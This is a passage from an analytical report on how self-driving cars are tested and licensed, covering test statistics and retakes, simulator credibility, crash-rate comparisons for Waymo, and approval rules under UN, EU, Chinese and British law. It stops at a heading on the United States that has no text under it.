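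The argument from deliberate attacks applies only partly to ordinary traffic. Most drivers are not looking for a robotaxi's weak point, so it still matters how often a weakness comes up, which a targeted search cannot measure. It would make sense to base a licence score on random draws and use the targeted search to look for faults the draws missed.

### What three clean runs rule out

An examiner who repeats a case exactly may still get a different result. Modern driving systems rely heavily on deep learning, and Liu and colleagues describe their behaviour as inherently non-deterministic. Newer "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision, may make this worse. Japan raised these systems with a UN working group in October 2026. Its concerns included reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs,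 a site that summarises documents on vehicle regulation.

Mcity runs every case three times for this reason, but three runs are too few to reliably catch even a car that fails often. A car that hit the pedestrian half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of passing that case. In general, a car with a chance *p* of failing each run passes all three with probability (1 − *p*)³, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 63 per cent. Three clean runs therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 63 per cent.

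The examiner would need 29 clean runs of the case to exclude a failure chance above 10 per cent, and 299 to exclude one above 1 per cent. For all 723 cases in Mcity's 2025 test, the totals would be about 21,000 and 216,000 runs. Either total would take too long on a test track, but a simulator could manage it.

The test as a whole is much stricter than any one case, because a single collision in its 2,169 runs means failure. Even so, a system that fails one run in 1,000 would pass about 11 per cent of the time (0.999²¹⁶⁹ ≈ 0.11), assuming the runs are independent and equally risky. If the failures were concentrated in a few cases, a system with the same average failure rate would be less likely to pass.

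### The value of another try

An 11 per cent risk is tolerable if the system gets only one attempt. The table shows the chance that a system passes the full test at least once if its maker is allowed to keep retaking it without changing the system.

| Chance of failing a single run | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 30% | 70% |
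| 1 in 10,000 | 81% | 99% | Almost 100% |

With ten attempts, the system that fails one run in 1,000 has about a 70 per cent chance of getting a licence, although it drives no better on the tenth attempt than on the first. Limiting the maker to three attempts reduces this to 30 per cent. Doubling the number of runs in the test would reduce it to about 12 per cent, even with ten attempts allowed. But the system that fails one run in 10,000 would then pass on its first attempt only 65 per cent of the time, so good makers would need more retakes.

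FKA suggested that a maker should have to wait after a serious failure, for a period that depended on its explanation. This is better than a simple limit on attempts because it gives the maker a reason to find the cause. But no rule about official attempts can stop a maker from taking the test privately. Mcity's code and data are public, so a maker could run the simulated test as often as it liked and apply only when it expected to pass. A limit on official attempts therefore reduces the role of luck but doesn't prevent overfitting.

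The maker could also change a few lines of code and argue that the result was a new system, entitled to a new set of attempts. To prevent this, the examiner would have to count attempts by maker or by software family. A maker that often released small improvements would then use up its attempts faster than one that left known faults unfixed.

The new UN rules centre on the maker's safety case, but assessors can still run confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an explanatory note on the draft, tells assessors to choose scenarios that suit each system and its safety case. The tests may fall inside the system's operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. This is closer to Molina-Markham and colleagues' approach than to one exam for all systems.

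GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that, after a failed test, the assessor give the results to the manufacturer, which would run the same tests itself before any retake. If the manufacturer got the same results, it would develop a remedy and send the assessor evidence. If its results differed, the two sides would discuss the discrepancy.

That is a sensible way to deal with unpredictable software, but it also makes Templeton's cycle of failure and repair an official procedure. The assessor would need to test similar cases as well as the one the maker had just fixed. SAE's *ADS* (2026) proposed letting assessors vary the maker's scenarios and ask for evidence on situations the maker had left out. The extra evidence would follow "agreed upon protocols", so the maker would have some warning.

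### The ordinary road as a check

A self-driving car on a public street can detect few signs that it is being tested, and the traffic is unpredictable. This makes a road test hard to rehearse but also impossible to repeat exactly. SAE acknowledged this in another proposal to the UN group, under which confirmatory tests would check the accuracy of the maker's own testing, except for real-world tests that nobody can replicate precisely.

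A road test is also easy most of the time. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles, as in the earlier worked example, an examiner giving 30-mile tests would see one in about every 333 tests. She also can't make the test harder by putting people in danger, such as by sending a child into the road.

Road driving is more useful as a check on the other tests. The examiner could measure how closely the car follows others, how hard it brakes and how early it slows for a crossing, then compare the figures with those from the track in similar conditions. If the car keeps two seconds behind the vehicle ahead on the track but one second in town, the difference would need an explanation. Volkswagen's diesel cars failed this kind of comparison because they emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory.

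### When a simulated result counts

Random draws, long searches and hundreds of repetitions are practical only in simulation. At five minutes a run, Mcity's 2,169 runs would take 181 hours on a track, not counting retakes. A licence based on simulated runs would be reliable only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

Liu and colleagues write that a simulator can differ from reality mainly in what the car's sensors receive and in how people behave. Their comparison with crash records checked only the second, because Autoware did not have to detect other road users itself, in simulation or in the real Lincoln on the track. The similar crashes in simulation and on the track are therefore some evidence that the simulator reproduces Autoware's decisions, but not that it reproduces what a camera would see.

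To test the camera, Molina-Markham and colleagues printed three of the altered stop signs and drove a real vehicle towards them in a car park. The scores differed from the simulated ones, but the three signs ranked in the same order. This is the right kind of check, although with only three signs the orders would match by chance one time in six.

The new UN rules require makers to show that their test environments are credible, UN News reported. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says this covers track and road testing as well as simulation. Under the March draft, authorities would judge whether a test environment was suitable and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A June proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would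 also require makers to document the purpose and limitations of each set of simulation tools. A simulator that reproduces dry roads well might then count as evidence for dry roads only.

The rules do not specify in detail how to make this judgement, but a new standard from ISO, the international standards body, offers a method. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue lists the standard, ISO/PAS 34506, as published on 7 October 2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of assessment: how well the simulation environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. The last level matters because even an excellent motorway simulator gives poor evidence about driving in a car park.

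The standard covers both open-loop and closed-loop simulation. In an open-loop test, the software responds to a recording that stays the same whatever the software decides. In a closed-loop test, its decisions change what happens next, so if it brakes, the gap to the car ahead grows. Only a closed-loop test can show whether the car would have avoided a crash, but small errors in the simulator can build up during the run.

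The standard for qualifying simulators does not evaluate how well a driving system performs or validate individual models, such as those of a camera or a car's brakes. Both need separate checks. The standard can support the evidence for a UN approval but does not replace the UN's own requirements. Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the standard, said it hoped the standard would be extended to the latest simulation methods.

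Regulators also haven't settled how much simulator error to allow. Suppose a simulated car stops 30 centimetres short of a pedestrian, but the simulator's stopping distances are accurate only to within half a metre. The car passes in simulation but might hit the pedestrian on a real road. A cautious examiner would require a gap larger than the simulator's error. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on allowing virtual tests in place of physical ones across the UN's vehicle regulations left issues outstanding, including credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, and that participants proposed another workshop for January.

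## What does passing show about safety on the road?

A pass shows that a system drove well enough in the test. To infer that it will also be safe on public roads, a regulator has to accept three further premises:

1. The scenarios represent the dangers that the system will meet.
2. The system behaves on the road as it did in the test.
3. The pass mark corresponds to an acceptable level of risk.

If any of these premises is false, a system can pass without cheating and still be dangerous. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2020) goes through scenario testing step by step and lists the assumptions that still need evidence, most of which concern one of these premises.

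### Dangers that nobody listed

The people who write test scenarios rely on expert knowledge, recorded data or both. Neurohr and colleagues point out that experts can overlook a danger and cannot work through every combination of the dangers they know. Ten features of a scene with five possible values each give nearly 10 million combinations. Recorded data help only if they contain some trace of the danger and come from places like those where the system will drive.

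A list that was complete on the day of the test would also go out of date. New kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and human drivers may change their habits once automated cars are common. Neurohr and colleagues conclude that somebody has to keep monitoring the cars and updating the scenarios for as long as the cars are in use.

London and Danks suggest measuring how much a list of test scenarios leaves out. During road trials, the developer would estimate how often the vehicle meets situations that its models did not anticipate, since these are probably correlated with failures. One unanticipated situation every 1,000 miles would be a strong sign that the list was too short, no matter how many scenarios the system had passed.

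Mcity's researchers matched their 14 scenarios to common types of crash between human drivers, but driverless vehicles have a different mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares federal reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which incidents counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit about eight times as often as it ran into the other vehicle.

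These figures are shares, so they do not show how often the cars crash, and Waymo accounts for 79 per cent of the incidents. But they suggest that a test based on human crashes concentrates on situations that Waymo's cars probably handle well already. The same test may suit a newcomer much better, since Autoware often failed when an oncoming car turned left across its path.

### Crashes in ordinary conditions

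Liu and colleagues write that over 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes occur without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and they conclude that a test should cover basic competence as well as rare cases. If they are right, a list of familiar situations can cover much of what a test needs to, which is some reassurance about the dangers it leaves out.

Their source for "over 90 per cent" is *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), a University of Central Florida study that compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation to about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. About 5 per cent of the 2,100 happened at roadworks or where an earlier incident had disrupted traffic, and the researchers attributed 1.8 per cent to inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both leaves about 93 per cent, which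 is probably where the figure comes from.

That remainder mixes different kinds of crash. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver assistance, and in some of the others a person was driving the automated vehicle by hand. The calculation does not count bad weather as an unusual condition, although only 73 per cent of the crashes happened in clear weather. Inattention is a category designed for people, so a low figure for software is little evidence of how well it drove.

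Separating out driver assistance strengthens the claim. The share of crashes that happened at disrupted places was about 7.5 percentage points higher for driver assistance than for automated systems, which implies that the share for automated systems was between 1 and 2 per cent. For human drivers, it was 1.3 per cent.

But such places can be high-risk even if they account for a small share of crashes, because cars spend so little time in them. If they account for 0.5 per cent of all miles and 1.5 per cent of crashes, each mile there is about three times as dangerous as an ordinary one. The finding is therefore a good reason to test everyday driving thoroughly, but it does not justify giving up the search for rare dangers.

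Abdel-Aty and Ding also found that, in matched comparisons, the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones. The size of that effect is doubtful, since dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of automated-vehicle crashes than of human-driven ones. Mcity's licensing test assumes daylight, so it would miss any such weakness.

### What the age limit does

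Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2016 that a road test good enough for a 16-year-old is not good enough for a self-driving car. His reason was that a licence also requires the driver to be at least 16, so a 12-year-old who drives brilliantly and knows every rule still cannot get one. The age limit is meant to ensure, at least roughly, that drivers are mature enough to notice when something is wrong, stop the car safely, improvise, and allow for other people's mistakes, so examiners don't have to test for these abilities. An age limit cannot provide that assurance for software designed a few months ago.

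Koopman's argument is close to London and Danks's point that an examiner assumes a person who manages a simple course can also manage real roads. Koopman also explains where the assumption comes from, and so what might replace it. In place of age, he wanted the maker to show, before the car took any driving test, that it had engineered the system rigorously.

Defenders of automation reply that software does not drive drunk or look at a phone, and that it can learn from the experience of an entire fleet. Koopman accepted that this could make driving safer, but said that avoiding stupid mistakes is different from having good judgement. His objection seems decisive against giving a car the ordinary human road test. It is weaker against Mcity's test, which stages emergencies, but only ones that people have anticipated.

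### When small changes matter

Scenario tests, including Mcity's, commonly rely on the assumption that a vehicle that passes in one case will also pass in similar cases. Neurohr and colleagues doubt this holds for machine learning, because a minor change in the input can cause a misclassification.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes image-recognition software that stopped recognising a car and a bus after alterations so slight that the presentation had to magnify them. Developers train such software on pictures instead of writing down what a car looks like, so the pictures in effect become the specification. If a moderately rare object is missing from the pictures, the software may not treat it as a person would, even when it looks almost the same as a familiar object.

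A driving test also usually examines a car in good working order. Koopman and Wagner fed faulty data to the software of autonomous vehicles and robots, a method called fault injection. This exposed systems that failed to reject out-of-date data or mishandled a clock that jumped or ran backwards, and it commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed. A car might pass every cut-in test with working sensors and still do something dangerous when a camera image freezes for two seconds, so a licence based on driving scenarios alone would leave such failures largely untested.

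### Setting the pass mark

A regulator needs something like a number of crashes per million miles to say what risk it is accepting. A pass in Mcity's licensing test does not provide this. The Driving Intelligence Test does, and a regulator could compare its result with the human crash rate, but estimates of that rate differ. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the simulator that Mcity uses, put Autoware at 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles and the average human at 1.86 per million, a ratio of about 2,000. The later ratio of about 1,000 came partly from a higher human rate, 3.00 per million. The difference hardly matters for Autoware, but a system with 2.5 crashes per million miles would fail against the earlier human rate and pass against the later one.

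### Excluding bad drivers

The best reply to all these objections is that a test can be necessary without being sufficient. Even without a complete list of dangers, we can conclude that the version of Autoware that hit a pedestrian in a low-risk case should not carry passengers. Koopman himself wrote that an acceptance test can at most prove a system unsafe, and proving some systems unsafe before they reach the road is useful.

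Passing is a necessary condition only if every acceptable system would pass, and Mcity's rule that one collision fails the whole test is too strict to meet that standard. The licensing test also sets up each conflict in advance, so a car gets no credit for avoiding conflicts, for instance by not lingering in another driver's blind spot. Liu and colleagues count such avoidance as part of safe driving but measure it only in the Driving Intelligence Test. A cautious car that other drivers rarely cut in front of could fail one very hard cut-in and still crash less often than people do.

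A regulator that only wanted to keep out incompetent systems could require every system to pass all the low- and medium-risk cases, and publish the results of the hardest cases without requiring a pass. That rule would be easier to defend than the present one, but it would let through more systems that handle emergencies poorly.

### 275 million miles without a death

A driving record does not rely on the first two premises, because the dangers are real and the car is on the road. Its main drawback is that serious crashes are so rare that a useful record takes a very long time to build up.

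Suppose that deaths occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn). To be 95 per cent confident that a system is safer than human drivers, the distance must be so long that a system exactly as dangerous as they are would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/λ

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a self-driving system would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. At the American rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 2.996 deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the system had at most half the human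 death rate would take about 550 million miles without a death.

Koopman and Wagner did a similar calculation for New York's taxis, which had seven crashes involving death or serious injury in about 941 million miles. The taxis averaged 134 million miles between such crashes. A test would have to cover about three times that distance, 401 million miles, without such a crash. The city's 13,437 taxis would cover this in about five months. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving as far as a taxi does, would take 57 years.

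Both calculations assume that the test miles resemble later driving and that the system stays the same. The second assumption is doubtful for software that changes every few weeks. Less serious crashes are much more frequent, so researchers can compare them after far fewer miles. But a car with few minor crashes will not necessarily have few fatal ones.

### Waymo's record

The strongest independent comparison so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. Waymo's own online safety hub covers more than five times as many miles, up to June 2026, and also uses human crash rates for surface streets.

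| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

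The IIHS result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Companies must report many contacts so slight that a human driver would never call the police. The three researchers read every report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, including doubtful ones. They kept 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes. If they had counted all 372, the rate would have been 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate.

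*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* reported one crash for every 42,017 miles of automated driving from 2014 to 2017, against one for about every 500,000 miles in conventional cars. This comparison made the automated cars look much worse than they were, because California's reports also included very minor contacts.

Judging which crashes were reportable is subjective, but errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 crashes, nearly half of those they left out. Across all companies, the police were involved in only 16 per cent of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable.

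The results for individual cities are weaker. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes. Cyclists were involved in three crashes, too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers.

The study found no deaths, but this is very little evidence about how deadly the fleet is. Teoh and colleagues' figures imply that human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would still have had a one-in-three chance of recording none.

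The newer figures are much more informative about severe crashes. They amount to about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's total mileage is also close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not satisfy RAND's test, because the published category combines deaths with serious injuries and RAND's human death rate includes motorways and country roads. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the data, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

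### Which human drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with all the drivers in its cities, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, which it says measures the cars' effect on present-day traffic. This is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis reduce harm, but it is a low standard for a licence, because no examiner would pass a candidate just for driving better than an average that includes drunk motorists. A crash rate for attentive drivers would be a better standard, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive.

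*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with drivers of the latest generation of cars, many with modern driver assistance. Compared with these drivers, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90 per cent lower and its property claims 86 per cent lower. Each reduction was only two percentage points smaller than in the comparison with drivers in general. Better equipment in the human-driven cars would therefore remove little of Waymo's advantage.

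The choice of area and method makes a bigger difference. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report, but the same adjustment would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS figure covers a wider urban area, and Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy and dangerous. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is 90 per cent below its benchmark and would be 47 per cent below the IIHS one. The rate is lower than both benchmarks, but a regulator that quoted only the 90 per cent figure would be relying on a good deal of modelling.

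Crash reporting rules also differ between states. Human drivers in Phoenix had nearly twice as many police-reported crashes per million miles as those in San Francisco (4.63 against 2.40), yet their injury crash rates were almost the same (1.33 and 1.27). A system with three police-reported crashes per million miles would be below the human average in Phoenix but above it in San Francisco. Arizona's reporting threshold was $300 of damage and California's was $1,000, which may explain part of the difference between the cities.

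Comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers can also mislead if the crash rates use different units. In 2022 the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make the company look almost twice as bad.

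Empty cars complicate any comparison of injuries, because about half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang found an injury in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human-driver ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the difference. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues note, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel it out, but it does not show that the software drives better.

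None of these benchmarks establishes how safe is safe enough. Teoh and colleagues write that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe", and Waymo uses its safety case to decide that.

### Comparing scores with crashes

The most direct way to validate a driving test is to check whether systems with better scores have fewer crashes. Liu and colleagues did not compare Autoware's scores with its own crashes on public roads.

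Testing whether scores predict crash rates would require several systems, each with a test score and a reliable crash rate, and American data are not yet good enough for this. Waymo publishes its mileage, but other companies release little or none. The IIHS researchers counted 41 possibly reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but could not calculate a rate from them. They want the federal government to require every company to report its miles by month and location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. If the companies' systems also took a common test, researchers could compare the scores with the crash rates.

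## What do governments require before a self-driving car is approved?

Most governments ask the maker to argue that its system is safe, and then check the argument. Some also test the car themselves. Their rules also differ in who decides on approval, what evidence the maker has to supply, and whether there is a pass mark. Governments have had to write these rules without knowing whether a driving test predicts a system's crash rate, because nobody has yet shown that it does.

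### Two UN rules with different legal force

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. They cover mostly the same material but come under different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. The other text comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval for vehicle safety, such as the United States. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) identifies this second text as Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

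Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement, which gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the members object. It will not apply in any country that has objected. In June, UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in roughly a month, but that cannot be right for Regulation 185.

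The Global Technical Regulation needed only the forum's vote, but manufacturers cannot get a car approved under it directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is then expected to start adding some or all of the text to its own rules. A country that cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing.

### What a maker has to show under the UN rules

A company seeking approval for a robotaxi that will serve one city would first need a safety management system covering development, production and use, with regular internal and external audits. The company would then describe the car's operational design domain, including the types of road, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic.

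The safety case comes next, and Sidley calls it the draft's "center of gravity". The company must identify the hazards in that city, explain how it has dealt with each one, and argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. It draws its evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads, and must show that each test environment is credible. The car also needs a recorder that stores safety-related data in a standard format the authority can read. After approval, the company must monitor the cars and report safety-relevant events.

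The authority reviews all this and can run its own confirmatory tests. The European Commission's proposed explanation of these tests, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow an assessor to do them in simulation if the simulator was suited to the task. That would save a lot of track time, but if the assessor used the company's own simulator, both the company and the assessor could miss an error in it.

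According to Sidley, the draft that the UN working group approved in January requires the system to drive without causing a collision, to detect and respond to whatever matters for driving, and to try to reduce the severity of a crash it cannot avoid. The general standard is a "competent and careful human driver". There is no numerical pass mark, so the authority has to judge whether the company's argument meets that standard.

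The drafters intended the two texts to rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained this at a March meeting, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the meeting report.

Relying on judgement is riskier when countries recognise each other's approvals. If one authority accepts a weak safety case, the others that apply the regulation may have to accept the approval. A maker can also choose where to apply, so it has a reason to look for the most lenient authority. Switzerland asked in January whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also covered countries that recognise an approval granted elsewhere. Britain replied that they covered only the authority granting it.

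The forum is preparing guidance to help authorities interpret Regulation 185 more consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum could adopt it in March 2027. The regulation may therefore take effect about two months before the guidance. Some countries wanted the guidance sooner, while others worried that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

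The requirements will probably change too. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group has asked to continue its work, with at least two rounds of amendments and final drafts by January 2029. Those amendments could add numerical criteria, though the request does not commit the group to any.

### The European Union's partial driving test

The European Union has had its own rules since 2022, which are much closer to a driving test. They apply to fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, travelling a predefined route between fixed points, and valet parking. A robotaxi confined to one district could therefore qualify, but not a private car that drives itself wherever its owner likes.

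A national type-approval authority decides whether to approve the vehicle, usually with help from a designated testing body called a technical service. The European Commission requires much of the same evidence as the UN rules, including a certificate, valid for at most three years, for the maker's safety management system. The maker hands over a file on the design but keeps its most confidential analyses at its own premises, where assessors can inspect them. The assessors make spot checks to see whether the safety argument is logical and whether the maker has built what it describes.

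The authority must also feed the system false signals that imitate a component failure and check how it reacts. Koopman and Wagner recommended this technique, called fault injection, which has no equivalent in an ordinary driving exam.

The authority must then carry out or witness a minimum set of driving tests, wherever they fit the operational design domain. These include keeping a lane for at least five minutes, changing lanes, handling junctions and roundabouts, obeying a police officer's signals, and avoiding a stopped car that comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves. One test checks that the car does not brake hard for something harmless, such as a manhole cover. Simulation can support the application but cannot replace these physical tests.

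### A pass mark for cut-ins

For some scenarios, the European rules do set a numerical pass mark. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is above a threshold. The Commission's figures correspond to this formula:

threshold = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the hardest braking expected of the car (6 m/s²), ρ is the delay before it starts braking (0.1 seconds), and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). For a shuttle whose passengers stand or wear no seat belts, β is 2.4 m/s² and τ is 0.12 seconds, because hard braking would throw them over.

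Multiplying each threshold by the closing speed gives the shortest gap at which the car still has to avoid the crash.

| Closing speed | Ordinary automated car | Shuttle with standing passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4.0 m (0.71 s) | 7.3 m (1.32 s) |
| 40 km/h | 13.1 m (1.18 s) | 27.5 m (2.47 s) |
| 60 km/h | 27.3 m (1.64 s) | 60.5 m (3.63 s) |

A car fails if it hits a vehicle that cuts in 15 metres ahead at a closing speed of 40 km/h. A shuttle full of standing passengers might still pass after the same collision, because the rules do not require it to stop in that distance. The requirement to avoid a collision applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

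Mcity used the braking of human drivers to separate hard cases from impossible ones. The Commission's formula instead assumes a reaction time of a tenth of a second, which no human driver could match. This seems the better approach for a machine, since it does not excuse a crash just because a human driver would also have crashed. The requirement also applies in all conditions, whereas Mcity's licensing test assumes dry weather. No car can brake at 6 metres per second squared on ice, so a manufacturer would have to make the car approach other traffic more slowly there or exclude icy roads from its domain.

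In towns and on country roads, the system must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h, when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h. If something hides the person, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Autoware would probably have trouble meeting these requirements, since it hit most of the pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in Mcity's test.

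### How fixed the European test is

The authority chooses the speeds, positions and road curvature for each test, and records them so that others can repeat the test. This is similar to publishing the range of possible values but not the exact ones.

The regulation requires "sufficient test coverage" without specifying how many runs are enough. Two authorities could easily interpret that differently, so a system approved in one member state may not have faced the same tests as a system approved in another. The European Commission (2025) has issued guidance on the tests that authorities conduct, as a second addendum to an interpretation document it first published in 2024.

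A maker may also depart from the listed parameters, including the cut-in figures, if it documents its own safety measures, supports them with data from the road, and shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Some flexibility is sensible, since nobody can foresee every design, but it makes the pass mark partly negotiable.

The regulation requires that the system not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A robotaxi with an excellent average safety record would fail the second condition if it handled school buses worse than people do.

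The Commission also suggests a figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European accident data, though makers may use other measures. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, or about a third of the rate RAND used for human drivers in America. No maker could demonstrate this rate before its vehicles go on sale. By RAND's method, doing so would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years. The figure can guide the design, but the authority has to accept an argument that the system will meet it.

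### Who chooses the dummy?

The March 2026 amendment sets a stricter rule for automated valet parking: the car must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its direction of travel, even if they appear suddenly. Based on the braking figures in the cut-in formula, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 1.3 metres from 10 km/h, so in practice it must drive slowly wherever a pillar could hide a child.

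The European Commission lists eight positions for an object in the car's path, including behind a curve and at the top of a ramp. Testers also cover a sensor, cut the wireless connection and place hard-to-see objects at random points. The authority sets the criteria for passing.

The weak point is the test object, which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The maker specifies its size, so the maker of a system that cannot detect a toddler could propose a test with a larger dummy. An alert authority would refuse, and the original regulation directs assessors to pay special attention to children and prams. Even so, the maker should not set the dummy's size.

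Tesla's pending approval in the EU is for driver assistance that a person must supervise, so it is unrelated to these tests.

### China combines a safety case with tests

China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. The standard replaces a recommended one from 2024 and sets a legal minimum for entering the market, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automatic parking. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, with a transition period until 1 July 2028.

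China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology controls which vehicles may enter the market. IGARR's *China* (2026), which describes the version from March, lists three kinds of assessment: a check of what it translates as "maintenance requirements", an assessment of the safety case, and conformity tests. According to *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (Tang and Zhou, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, makers must also carry out their own simulation, track and road tests during development.

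China helped draft the UN rules, and its representative told the drafters in January that China's national standard builds on the UN text with "additional and more detailed provisions". China's approach is evidence that a government can accept the UN's reasoning about safety cases and still prescribe tests.

The general standard is a qualified and attentive human driver, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). A Level 3 system must also monitor whether the person in the driver's seat can take over. If that person does not respond to a request to take over, the car must make the safest stop it can. TechNode reports that the standard also covers remote assistance.

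The standard does not cover most cars with automated features on Chinese roads. In the first half of 2026, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars sold in China had Level 2 assistance, the kind that Dongchedi tested. Regulators have written separate standards for Level 2. Only two Level 3 models received conditional permission in 2025.

Chinese officials are also working on how to test end-to-end systems, whose behaviour is hard to reproduce and explain. According to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles on 10 November 2026, including one on testing these systems. None of the six would be mandatory. Comments are due by 10 December.

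### Britain has an Act but not yet the rules

The "self-driving test" in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a legal condition, not a driving exam. A vehicle satisfies it if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The Secretary of State decides whether to authorise the vehicle, guided by a statement of safety principles that must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

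How a maker will prove this depends on later rules. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* lists type approval, authorisation, operator licensing and in-use monitoring among the areas that still need secondary legislation, guidance or procedures. Ministers could include a common driving test in these rules, but the law firm expects makers to prepare by developing robust safety cases.

### The United States leaves the decision to the maker

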